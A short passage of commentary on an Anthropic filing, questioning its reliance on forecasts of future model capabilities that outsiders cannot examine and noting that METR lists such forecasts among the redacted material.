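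Using forecasts makes sense because a benchmark trend reflects research that has already happened. But relying on forecasts makes the decision depend on evidence that outsiders can't examine. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted.
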